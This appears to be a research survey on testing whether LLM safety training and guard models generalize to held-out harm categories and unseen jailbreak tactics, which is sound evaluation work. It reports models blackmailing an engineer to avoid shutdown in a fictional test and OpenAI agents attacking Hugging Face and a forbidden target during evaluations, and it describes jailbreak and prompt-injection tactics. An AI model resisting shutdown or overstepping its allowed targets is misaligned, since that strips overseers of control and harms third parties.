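# Testing whether safety training generalizes to held-out harms

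## What it means to test safety training on harms it has not seen

Safety training teaches a language model, or a filter around it, to decline or block harmful requests. Developers train on a finite set of examples, sorted into harm categories such as fraud, hate speech and chemical weapons, but once the model is released, people will ask for things outside that set. Developers often claim that the protection carries over to these requests. They can check this with a held-out test, in which they deliberately leave one kind of request out of training and then see how the model handles it.

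An "unseen" harm is missing only from the safety training examples. Models still learn a lot about fraud or poisons from pretraining text, and without that knowledge they would hardly recognise an unfamiliar harmful request as harmful.

### How developers train refusals and filters

For years, safety training usually aimed to teach a refusal boundary, where the model either complies in full or refuses outright depending on what the user seems to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two prompts to o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training. Both prompts ask for the same electrical figures for setting off a firework charge remotely. o3 answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the blunter one.

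Their replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is based on the safety of the answer instead. Each training prompt belongs to a harm category with a written specification of what a safe answer may contain. In a supervised stage, the developers attach the specification to the prompt, record a model's reasoning and answer, discard unsafe answers, and train on the rest with the specification removed from the prompt. The model learns to answer directly, to give general guidance without operational detail, or to decline and suggest something safer. In the reinforcement-learning stage, each response then gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r = h × s*. An answer with *s* = 0 gets no reward, however useful it is. A fully safe but curt refusal with *h* = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2, while a fully safe refusal with good alternatives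 might get 0.7.

A good response to a harmful request may now contain several paragraphs of real help, so a test that only counts refusal phrases will misjudge the model. A person or another model has to judge whether the content is harmful. The scheme also assumes that each prompt has a category and a specification, but a harm that nobody anticipated has neither.

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Astroware's technical report *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that checks the user's prompt before the main model starts to answer. Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also checks the output, making a new prediction at every token (a word or piece of a word) so that it can stop an answer partway through. Companies combine such layers, as OpenAI does for its GPT-6 Astra model with trained refusals, safety classifiers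 and offline detection of misuse. A test result therefore applies to the layer the testers attacked, and a figure for the model alone may differ a good deal from one for the full system.

The training examples come mainly from two sources. The first is red teams, people or automated systems that try to make a model fail, whose attacks the developer can label and use for training. The second is a generator, meaning the model, prompts and rules that together produce a synthetic dataset. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules are a constitution, a written account of permitted and forbidden content. A model without refusal training writes queries across the constitution's categories, then harmful and harmless answers to each query, and the developers vary the results to widen coverage. Anthropic also shapes its main models with a much broader document of principles, *Claude's Constitution*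 (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026).

*HaloGuard 1.0* generates its data from a constitution with 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the generator writes a benign counterpart that keeps the topic and vocabulary and changes only the intent. The developers split the resulting 1,259,451 records into training, evaluation and test sets. They warn that freely generated prompts tend to be clean and uniform in style, which inflates apparent accuracy, and they tried to counter this by modelling the prompts on the style of real collections.

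### What a random split measures

Researchers usually split a dataset by shuffling it and setting aside a portion, say a tenth, for testing. No test example appears in training, but nearly all of them closely resemble training examples because they come from the same generator, fall into the same categories and use similar phrasing. A good score shows that the model can handle more examples of the same kind, and so has not just memorised its training prompts.

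A high score on held-out harmful prompts can be weak evidence that a model has learned to recognize harm. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained a model to answer harmful prompts with one fixed refusal and, in a separate comparison, with one fixed, fluent sentence unrelated to safety. Within about 100 steps, both targets reached near-perfect scores for word overlap with the target, on training and held-out prompts. Since the unrelated sentence scored about as well as the refusal, these scores don't show that the model understood harm. All the prompts were harmful, and adding harmless requests to the test set would have shown whether the model gave the same answer to every request.

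Language-processing researchers worried about random splits well before chatbots. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert et al., 2020) compared scores on random splits with scores on new samples from similar sources, such as the same newspapers' headlines a year later, for seven tasks. In one task, a classifier that had to detect whether two adjacent words had been swapped made 80% fewer errors than random guessing on the random split, but 45% fewer on new text. The choice of split also changed which system scored better. Removing one layer from a part-of-speech tagger lowered its accuracy on the random split but raised it on new text.

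The evidence is mixed. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) covers dividing words into meaningful parts in 19 languages. In one comparison, random-split scores matched scores on new test samples for all four model types, while splits built to be difficult gave scores that were too low (0.48 against 0.54 for one model). In another, difficult splits came closer, with an average gap of 0.09 against 0.15 for random splits. A random split probably predicts performance well when future data resemble the corpus and overestimates it otherwise. People trying to get around a safeguard have good reason to make their requests unlike the corpus. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers and found no universally right split; the choice depends on what the evaluation is for.

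### Four ways a test can be new

Researchers can deliberately separate training data from test data in many ways. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023), which concerns hate-speech detection, lists splits by word overlap, sentence structure and date. For safety training, four differences matter most: the harm category, the tactic, the data's source and its date. A tactic is the way someone presents a harmful request to get it past a safeguard.

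Suppose that all of a developer's safety examples come from one generator, date from 2025, and are plain requests for help with fraud. A typical example is "Write a letter that scares a pensioner into paying a fake tax bill." A tester can then vary one of these properties at a time.

- **Category:** the same generator, in the same year and just as plainly, asks for a note that bullies a classmate into leaving school.
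- **Tactic:** the generator asks for the tax letter as a prop in a school play.
- **Source:** a real user types the plain tax request in 2025, with spelling mistakes.
- **Time:** the developer reruns the generator in 2027, and it asks plainly for a letter about a tax that did not exist in 2025.

Each request is new in one respect and familiar in the other three. A model might recognize the school play as a pretext and still help the bully, so success on one kind of novelty doesn't support claims about the others.

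Real tests usually change several things at once. Data from a later period contains both new slang and new attacks, and holding out a whole dataset changes the source, the mix of categories and the labelling rules. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of such tests, points out that the origin of the difference between training and test data determines how much control the experimenter has, and therefore what conclusions the result can support. If several things change together and the score falls, the experimenter can't tell which change caused the drop.

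### Novelty comes in degrees

Whether a harm category is new depends on the taxonomy, and taxonomies differ in how finely they divide harms. *HaloGuard 1.0* counts roughly 9 to 14 categories in earlier open guard models and uses 2,940 subcategories itself. Holding out one category of ten removes a whole subject from training, but when one subcategory of 2,940 is held out, closely related ones remain, probably with much the same vocabulary.

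A similar test holds out languages. The training data in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) cover 44 of the 60 languages in its attack test. After training, attacks in the 16 held-out languages succeeded at most 1.2 percentage points more often than attacks in the trained ones. The paper attributes this to refusal behaviour that transfers between languages, which seems fair. However, the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar harms, because only the language of the requests was new.

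Safety training can improve a model's score on a test that closely resembles the training data without improving its behaviour elsewhere. In work at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026, *Teaching Claude Why*) studied models that themselves act badly in a fictional dilemma, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown, which is a different failure from answering harmful requests. They trained a model on synthetic scenarios built much like the test. The best version cut the misbehaviour rate from 22% to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data, but training of this sort did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. A far smaller dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, brought the same improvement on the test and did better on a broader assessment. The low test score was much stronger evidence of general improvement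 with this second dataset, because it was less like the test.

There is no agreed way to measure that distance for prompts. Søgaard and colleagues used a statistical measure to choose test sets as far as possible from the training data within the same corpus. In four of the seven tasks, models still performed better on these test sets than on new samples.

### The measures

Most results on this subject use a few metrics. The guard-model examples below, except the one for AUC, assume 100 harmful and 900 harmless prompts.

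| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response rate; attack success rate when the requests are attacks | Share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully | 30 harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests: 3% |
| Over-refusal rate | Share of harmless requests that the model declines or a filter blocks | 20 refusals of 500 harmless requests: 4% |
| True positive rate, or recall | Share of harmful items that the guard flags | 90 of 100: 90% |
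| False positive rate | Share of harmless items that the guard flags | 45 of 900: 5% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) | Recall 0.90, precision 90/135 = 0.67: F1 = 0.77 |
| AUC, the area under the curve of true against false positive rates | Chance that a random harmful item gets a higher harm score than a random harmless one | Harmful items score 0.9 and 0.4, harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1; the harmful item is higher in 3 of 4 pairs: 0.75 |

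Small differences between harmless-response rates near 100% can be large in practice. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of violating requests, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 4, and called the improvement slight. But the harmful-response rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. These rates should be reported with the over-refusal rate, because a model that refuses every request would score perfectly on harmful ones. Anthropic reports both in its July 2026 account of Claude Opus 5.

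F1 is hard to compare across test sets because it depends on the share of items that are harmful. If the guard in the table were given 100 harmless prompts instead of 900, with the same error rates, its F1 would rise from 0.77 to 0.92. AUC doesn't depend on that share, or on the threshold the developer sets for blocking. But a deployed guard does use a threshold, and on unfamiliar data all its scores may drift down together, so that harmful prompts fall below the threshold while AUC stays the same.

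### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test is a set of prompts written in advance. It is easy to repeat and gives every model the same questions, but the comparison may still be unfair. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers wrote to break earlier GPT models. Those models did worse on it than Astra, as OpenAI says one should expect, so some of Astra's lead may reflect how the attackers built the set. To test generalization, OpenAI took half the prompts from a held-out attacker, which had supplied no training data.

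An adaptive attacker reads the model's reply and changes approach. OpenAI's multi-turn test works this way and gives the attacker a budget of *n* attempts. The model passes only if all *n* fail to extract unsafe help, so the result depends heavily on the budget. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for *n* = 100. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns does better than the formula, and one who keeps repeating a failed approach does worse.

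Whether an attacker adapts is separate from whether the developer held it out of training. A developer can test against an adaptive attacker that also supplied the training data, or against fixed prompts from a source not used in training. OpenAI describes its multi-turn attackers as both adaptive and held out, and as "quite different" from those in training, but does not quantify the difference. Human red teams who start after training ends are usually an even harder test.

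### Why every holdout is a stand-in

Anyone who writes a test item about a harm has already foreseen that harm. A designer can therefore only leave a known harm out of training and use it as a substitute for the unforeseen ones.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested existing defences for image classifiers on attacks absent from training, including four they invented for the purpose, and found little robustness. The defences' builders had not foreseen these attacks, which is as close as a benchmark gets to real unforeseen attacks. Anyone who trained a later defence, however, could study them.

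Sometimes developers write a test for a harm only after it has happened. In July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation built around hard hacking puzzles. OpenAI then wrote a good test for that failure, with similar puzzles and a tempting but forbidden target nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra in none. OpenAI says it built no training environments to imitate the test, although it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training. It also cautions that zero attacks on this test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

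Using results on held-out harms to predict how a model will handle future ones assumes that the harms a designer thought of and withheld from training resemble those nobody has thought of yet. Testing more held-out harms, which differ more from the training harms and from one another, makes this assumption more plausible. It cannot verify the assumption, because somebody has already thought of any harm used in a test.

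## Holding out whole harm categories

Leave-one-category-out testing is the most direct way to check whether safety training protects against a harm that was missing from the training data. A researcher trains a model on every harm category but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each category. With ten categories, this takes ten training runs, plus one on the full dataset for comparison. Most of the work is making sure that the training data contains no examples of the category left out.

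### The procedure

1. Choose a taxonomy before looking at any results.
2. Label every example with all the categories it touches. A request for an email that impersonates a bank to steal passwords is both fraud and cybercrime.
3. Remove every example that touches the target category, even if its main label is something else.
4. Add new examples from the remaining categories until the dataset is back to its original size. Otherwise the model may do worse just because it had less training data.
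5. Train the model, then test it on the target category and on harmless requests about the same subject.
6. Restore the target category, choose another, and repeat.

The researcher also has to decide whether to keep harmless training examples that are close to the target category. If the target is chemical weapons, for example, keeping ordinary chemistry questions with helpful answers may teach the model that chemistry questions always deserve an answer, and it would then do worse on the test. Keeping them is probably more realistic, though, since a developer who hasn't foreseen a harm will still train on harmless questions around it. If a written policy guides the training, the researcher should also delete its passage about the target category.

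Step 3 is easy to get wrong. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) needed each set of examples to cover a single harm, so when they compared two categories, they excluded prompts that fell into both. For instance, a request for malware that steals personal data could not count as a malware example if the test was about privacy.

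In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges, Claude and Gemini, each check 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content. The judges flagged two prompts, which the researchers removed before choosing 500 of the rest for training. The same check on 700 prompts about illegal activities found no misinformation. A low count could mean that the categories barely overlap or that the judges missed some overlap, so a person should also read a sample of the prompts that passed.

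Cleaning can leave too few examples, so it helps to set a minimum in advance. If a model answers 10 of 50 test prompts harmfully, the measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 33%.

### How much of the benefit carries over

A harmful-response rate of 20% on the missing category means little on its own. Safety training may have brought it down from 80%, or it may have been 20% all along. To find out, the researcher tests three versions of the model on the target category:

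- *h₀* is the harmful-response rate with no safety training.
- *h₁* is the rate after safety training without the target category.
- *h₂* is the rate after safety training that includes it.

The share of the benefit that the model keeps without seeing the category is

*(h₀ − h₁) / (h₀ − h₂)*.

Suppose the three rates are 80%, 20% and 5%. Training on the other categories lowered the rate by 60 points, and training on all categories lowered it by 75, so the share is 60/75 = 0.8. A share of 1 means examples from the target category added no further protection. A share of 0 means no protection carried over from the other categories, and a negative share means training on them made the model worse on the target category.

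The ratio is too noisy to be useful when *h₀* is already low. Suppose the three versions give 12, 10 and 8 harmful answers on 200 test prompts. The ratio is 2/4 = 0.5, but one more harmful answer from the middle version would lower it to 0.25, and one fewer would raise it to 0.75. If *h₀* equals *h₂*, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero.

Low starting rates are common because most released chat models have already had safety training. Starting from such a model also spoils the holdout, since its developer probably trained it on the target category. Researchers therefore need a model that follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse.

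### Training on one harm and testing on another

Del Pinal and colleagues ran a harsher test than leave-one-category-out by training models on just one harm category and testing them on others. They began with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and taught it to follow instructions without any safety training. It then gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark.

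The researchers wrote four constitutions. Three were based on schools of ethics that judge actions by their consequences, by duties, or by the actor's character, and the fourth required the AI to be subordinate to humans. For each constitution, a larger model critiqued and revised the small model's harmful answers until the answers followed the rules. The researchers then trained one broad model on 500 safety examples from many categories and two narrow models, one on 500 examples about harassment and the other on 500 about illegal activities. Every model also trained on 500 ordinary helpful examples, so all the training sets were the same size.

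The table shows harmful-response rates on the two categories the researchers screened out of the narrow training sets. Before safety training, the rates were 97.6% for chemical and biological harms and 90.7% for misinformation. The formula above gives the shares, with the narrow model as *h₁* and the broad model as *h₂*.

| Constitution | Chemical and biological: trained on harassment only | Broad | Share kept | Misinformation: trained on illegal activities only | Broad | Share kept |
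|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 31.9% | 13.8% | 0.78 | 24.4% | 5.2% | 0.78 |
| Duties | 36.7% | 7.6% | 0.68 | 15.2% | 3.0% | 0.86 |
| Character | 44.3% | 8.6% | 0.60 | 13.3% | 4.1% | 0.89 |
| Subordinate | 44.3% | 10.5% | 0.61 | 28.9% | 24.1% | 0.93 |

Most of the benefit carried over in all eight cases. This is good evidence that safety training can generalize beyond its own examples, and training on all the other categories would probably have worked better. But the models trained on harassment still gave harmful answers to at least 32% of chemical and biological requests, which is too high for a product.

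The subordinate constitution shows why the ratio should be read alongside the raw rates. It kept the largest share on misinformation, 0.93, but its narrow model had the worst rate in that column. The share is high mainly because the broad model also did badly.

Another comparison from the same data shows why cleaning matters. The models trained only on illegal activities gave harmful answers to between 4.8% and 14.3% of chemical and biological requests, about as few as the broad models did. But the researchers had screened that training set for misinformation, not for chemical or biological content. One of their chemical and biological test prompts is a question about where to buy party drugs, and a collection of prompts about illegal activities could easily contain something similar. The low rates may therefore be due to either transfer or overlap between the training and test prompts.

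Del Pinal and colleagues also left out HarmBench's copyright items. Even their broad models did badly on these, as did larger models with full safety training. They suspect that their training data had few decent copyright examples. Excluding the items makes sense for comparing constitutions, but it omits useful evidence about generalization. If they are right about the cause, copyright was close to a natural holdout, and the safety training did not generalize to it. Copyright may be a special case, since a request for song lyrics looks much more innocent than a request for bomb-making instructions. Still, the overall averages would have been worse with the copyright items included.

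HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so it can't reveal over-refusal. These models took sides on ethical statements in another of the study's tests, which suggests they weren't refusing everything. Their responses to harmless requests about chemistry and the news would have been better evidence.

### Why protection might carry over

If a model uses the same internal machinery to produce different kinds of harmful answers, training against one kind could weaken the others. Orgad and colleagues looked for such machinery in the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of three open chat models (models whose refusals they had got around) and gave each weight *W* a score:

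*I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W*,

averaged over the examples. Here *L* is the loss, which is high when the model finds the harmful answer unlikely. Setting *W* to zero changes the loss by roughly −*I(W)*, so a strongly negative score marks a weight that helps to produce the harmful answer. They set the most negative ones to zero, but spared any that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or some 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers. Removing weights identified from malware examples alone also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm, and adult content. The weights for malware and for physical harm overlapped substantially, but there was almost no overlap with the weights for answering trivia questions.

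This makes transfer between categories more plausible, but the experiment removed weights rather than teaching refusals. The separation between harmful and ordinary abilities also appeared mainly in models that had already been through alignment training. That training presumably covered all the harms in the test, and it may be why they share weights. It is therefore unclear whether a harm that safety training never covered would share those weights too. The pruned models also refused harmless questions about personal finance more often.

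### Categories that are rare in training

Real training sets seldom lack a known harm category completely, but many contain very few examples of some. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured what happens to these categories in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They trained versions of three open models, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters, whose built-in refusals had been removed. The standard method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one.

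An AI labeller then assigned each training and test prompt to one of eleven harm categories or to "other". Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data together accounted for 14% of training prompts and 39% of test prompts. After standard DPO, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of test prompts in these rare categories, compared with 16.5% in the common ones.

The "other" group counted as common and had a rate of 51.8%, though many of its prompts weren't clearly harmful. Without it, the rate for common categories falls to about 13.8%, so the gap between common and rare categories is wider than it looks. Some of the rare categories are also debatable as harms. Political campaigning and unqualified professional advice had rates above 42%, perhaps because models don't readily classify such requests as harmful. Without these two, the rate for rare categories is still about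 27%.

Even so, rarity explains only part of the pattern. Child sexual abuse made up 0.9% of the training data, and the models gave no harmful answers about it. Illegal activity made up 26.1% of the data, and the models gave harmful answers 21.6% of the time. That rate was higher than the one for adult sexual content, which made up only 2.1% of the data. Some harms are probably easier to recognize, or the stripped models never fully lost their refusals for them. Kumar and colleagues don't give a starting rate of harmful answers for each category, so nobody can calculate what share of the benefit carried over.

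Giving each request only one label causes a further problem. Fraud and malware are usually illegal, so the large "illegal activity" category may have taught the models something about both. A rare label doesn't necessarily mean that the training data contained few similar requests.

Kumar and colleagues' own method sorts the training pairs from easy to hard and trains in three stages. It lowered the harmful-response rate from 29.7% to 7.5% in the rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common ones. They stress that the rare categories gained more, which is true in percentage points, but the relative reductions are nearly the same, at 75% and 73%. After training, prompts in the rare categories were still about 1.7 times as likely to get a harmful answer.

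### Guard models and unfamiliar policies

Guard models face a version of the same problem. With each request, many of them receive a written policy that lists the forbidden categories. In theory, a company can then swap in its own policy without retraining the guard.

*Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five guards from Meta, Google and IBM. For familiar policies, it used test sets built around the categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium. The main unfamiliar policy came from financial services and had categories such as impartiality and disclosure of confidential information. The paper compared each guard with the general chat model from the same family, which had not been specially trained as a guard.

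| Guard | F1, familiar policy | F1, financial policy | F1 of the general model, financial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Every guard did worse on the financial policy, and four of the five did worse than the general model. The paper's introduction reports a drop of more than 24 points in F1, but the largest drop in these results is 19 points, for ShieldGemma 2B.

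The comparison with the general models is stronger evidence than the drop in F1, because each guard and its general model are scored on the same test. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 45% of the violations in the financial test, while its general model missed 17%. About 80% of the items each model flagged were real violations, so the guard missed more violations even though its flags were no more accurate.

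This still isn't a clean category holdout, because the guards' makers chose the training data and the financial test differs from it in source and style as well as category. Liu and colleagues came closer by training two small guards themselves on a general safety dataset. On the financial policy, Gemma 2 2B's F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.75, while Llama 3.2 1B's rose from 0.54 to 0.71, though Llama had started out flagging nearly everything. Both became almost unable to identify which financial rule a request broke, with F1 on that task falling from 0.19 to 0.02 or less.

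The guards failed most on categories unlike those in the MLCommons list. In Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark that mixes familiar and new categories, the seven models in this part of the study missed an average of 3% of requests about illegal activity but 75% of requests in the misleading information category. A single score for "unseen policies" does not show this difference between categories.

To fix the problem, Liu and colleagues varied the policy during training. They deleted categories at random and had another model rewrite the rules so that previously allowed requests became violations. The guard then had to rely on the policy it was given instead of memorizing one. This raised the small Llama guard's F1 on the financial policy from 0.71 to 0.83. Training on duplicated examples to match the larger dataset's size gave only 0.67, so the gain didn't come from extra training alone. However,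 they used 800 financial examples for validation while developing the method, so the financial policy was not entirely unseen.

### How a taxonomy can make the test easy

A researcher can hold out a category and still leave most of its content in the training data. One of the datasets in the guard study has separate categories for violence, threats and harassment. If threats are held out, a model can learn nearly everything it needs from the other two. A broad category left in the training data, such as "illegal activities", has a similar effect because it may contain examples of almost any other harm.

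Taxonomies disagree on where to draw the lines between harm categories. In 2024 the developers of AIR-Bench, a benchmark with categories taken from government regulations and company policies, criticized existing safety benchmarks for taking theirs from earlier papers and intuition, which left lists that didn't match one another or the regulations. AIR-Bench's taxonomy has 314 categories at its finest level, while Liu and colleagues list 11 for the AIR-Bench prompts in their tests, so a category held out from this one benchmark could be broad or narrow.

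Researchers who hold out a category should therefore report how many examples they removed and how many of those came from other categories, and show some of the closest examples that remained. If several categories overlap heavily, researchers can hold them all out together. Del Pinal and colleagues took another sensible approach, choosing pairs of categories as far apart in meaning as possible, such as harassment and chemical weapons. This makes success more impressive, but failure is weaker evidence about new harms that closely resemble known ones.

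### Why hold out a category that developers would train on?

One objection to holding out a whole category, such as chemical weapons, is that developers would train on every category they knew about. The test therefore seems to measure a deliberately weakened model that nobody will release.

The weakened model is only for measurement, and the developer should release the one trained on every harm category. The released model will also encounter harms that nobody listed, and the holdout gives at least a rough estimate of how it will handle them.

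Del Pinal and colleagues found that the best method for known harms isn't always the best for unknown ones, which weakens the objection. Among their broad models, the constitution based on character was the safest overall, with a harmful-response rate of 4.4% compared with 7.8% for the one based on consequences. When they trained only on harassment, the constitution based on consequences was safer, at 18.5% compared with 22.0%. On misinformation, the broad models for consequences, duties and character were about equally safe, but after training on illegal activities alone, the one based on consequences was clearly worse than the other two. A developer who looked only at the broad models would have missed these differences. The study shows that the ranking can change, but it covers only one small model and two narrow training sets, so it can't establish which constitution is best.

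Developers also can't include every category that matters to their customers. For example, the developer of a general guard model may never have trained it on a bank's rules about impartial advice.

The more serious objection is cost, because a full rotation over a dozen categories requires a dozen extra rounds of safety training. Researchers have done this for small classifiers that detect prompt attacks, but it would be expensive for a frontier model. A developer could test a smaller model instead, but the result may not hold for the larger one. When Kumar and colleagues applied standard DPO to three sizes of the same model, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the larger models gave more harmful answers to unfamiliar prompts. They ran each size only once, so the trend is uncertain, but it suggests that tests on a small model could overstate how well safety training generalizes in a large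 one.

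## Holding out attack tactics

A model trained on every known harm category can still fail when someone presents a familiar harmful request in an unfamiliar way. To test for this, researchers leave a tactic out of training rather than a harm category. Common tactics include role play, false claims of authority, encoded text, conversations that approach the subject gradually, and automated searches that reword a request until the model answers. Plain requests also count as a tactic, and some safety datasets contain only those.

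### Separating the harm from the tactic

A single new attack tactic can expose a model in every harm category, while a new harm exposes it only to requests for that harm. For example, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which tracked attacks through 2023, reproduces an attack prompt that ends with a blank for the harmful request, which anyone can fill in with fraud, malware or poisons.

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) treat a prompt as a goal plus a framing and build pairs of prompts that share one and differ in the other. A tester can use such pairs to find out whether a model reacts to the goal or the framing. Some combinations will be missing, since not every goal makes sense in every framing.

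Holding out both harms and tactics removes a lot of training data. Suppose a dataset has ten harm categories and ten tactics, with the same number of examples for each of the 100 combinations. Holding out two categories and two tactics leaves 8 × 8 = 64 combinations for training. Of the other 36, 16 pair a familiar harm with a new tactic, 16 pair a new harm with a familiar tactic, and 4 pair a new harm with a new tactic. The table shows what we can learn from testing on each group.

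| | Tactic in training | Tactic held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in training | Whether the model learned what its developers taught it | Whether it recognizes a known harm in an unfamiliar presentation |
| Harm held out | Whether it recognizes a new harm in a familiar presentation, or has only learned to refuse that presentation | Whether protection survives when both are new; a failure doesn't reveal which one caused it |

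Every cell also needs harmless requests. Harmless role play tests whether a filter blocks all role play, and harmless questions about the same topics test whether it reacts only to topic words.

The top-left cell can also contain prompts that are new in a less obvious way. If all the fraud examples in training are plain and all the malware examples use role play, a role play about fraud is a new combination, even though the model has seen both fraud and role play.

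Safe behavior under one attack tactic is weak evidence of safe behavior under another. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse plainly worded illegal requests. The model then gave harmful answers to 3.5% of new plain requests and to 92% of requests that used persuasion. The 3.5% figure is a fair result for familiar tactics, but it would be badly misleading as a claim about unseen attacks.

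Two unseen tactics can also give very different results. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one automated attack got past a guard model in 3% of attempts and another in 19%. The more successful attack tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the other.

A large test set is weak evidence of generalization to new tactics if it covers only a few. The number of attempts, such as the 5,681 held-out attempts used for *Constitutional Classifiers*, doesn't show how many different tactics a test covers. Confidence intervals have the same limitation. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) cautions that its intervals describe uncertainty within the attack families it tested and do not measure generalization to unseen strategies.

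### Deciding whether a tactic is new

Researchers often name an attack after the program that produces it, but programs with different names may do nearly the same thing. PAIR and TAP, for example, both use a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly, and TAP builds on PAIR, so it would hardly be new to a model that had trained on PAIR. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) found similar average harm scores for the two against one defence. PAIR scored 38% and TAP 41% when the defence had trained on a single, different attack, and they scored 8% and 7% when it had trained on all six attacks in the study.

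*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers useful vocabulary for this. It calls a single technique, such as a persona or an encoding, a primitive. A composite combines two or more primitives, and a variant is a composite with all its details fixed. A tester can apply these terms as follows:

1. List the primitives in every training attack and every test attack.
2. Call a test tactic new only if it contains a primitive that no training attack contains.
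3. If training contains all its primitives but never together, call it a new combination. If only the wording, language or format differs, call it a variant.
4. Remove the harmful request from each attack, find the training attacks closest to what remains, and have a person read them side by side. Without this removal, two attacks may look similar only because they ask for the same thing.
5. Search the whole training set for the supposedly missing primitive, including examples that nobody labelled as attacks. A generator asked for varied prompts may well have written some role play.

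It is often unclear whether two attack types are distinct. *BASIS* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model processes. A detector trained on any one of six attack types also worked well on the other five. But one of the six is called "combined injection", and the others include several ways of overriding earlier instructions. The detector may have generalized, or the six types may be variants of one attack.

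Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, propose a statistical test based on the target model's internal activations. For each known attack source *k*, they measure how far a new prompt *x* is from that source's typical prompts and compare this distance with those of *n* stored prompts from the same source:

*pₖ(x) = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)*.

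If 4 of a source's 99 stored prompts are at least as far away as the new one, the value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. A low value is evidence that the new prompt did not come from that source. The test averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm only if every known source fits badly for three steps in a row.

This version detected unseen sources at a rate of 0.46, and another that used the whole history reached 0.65. An alarm is some evidence that a tactic is new, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it is old. Qian and colleagues define a source as an attack method applied to a particular model, so an old method used against a different model could count as new.

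### Tests on unfamiliar attack families

In 2024, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried to protect models against attacks absent from training. Ordinary adversarial training makes small changes to the input that cause the model to fail, then trains it to give the right output anyway. Latent adversarial training makes the changes in one of the network's hidden layers. If *f* is the part of the network up to that layer and *g* is the rest, training minimizes

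*L(g(f(x) + δ), y)*

for the worst change *δ* within a size limit, where *x* is the input, *y* the correct output and *L* the loss. Casper and colleagues hoped that changes inside the network could trigger failures whose inputs nobody had found.

A study of latent adversarial training tested an image classifier on 18 attacks from the 2019 benchmark *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. It excluded two others because they were too similar to the attacks used in ordinary adversarial training, which is the right way to hold out a family of attacks. The latent method improved the trade-off between accuracy on normal images and accuracy on attacked ones 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage was only 1.1%. The study did not test jailbreaks.

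Wang and colleagues later tested a chat model that other researchers had trained with a version of this method. It responded harmfully to 2% of persuasive requests, compared with 32% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model it was built on. Meta had already given Llama 3 8B Instruct safety training, which may have included persuasive requests.

Training against known attacks can also make a model weaker against others. Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of Casper and colleagues' image classifier less robust to the held-out attacks. *Beyond AUROC* similarly found that improving a jailbreak detector's coverage of one attack family could reduce its coverage of others. After fixing one weakness, developers should therefore retest the model on every other attack family.

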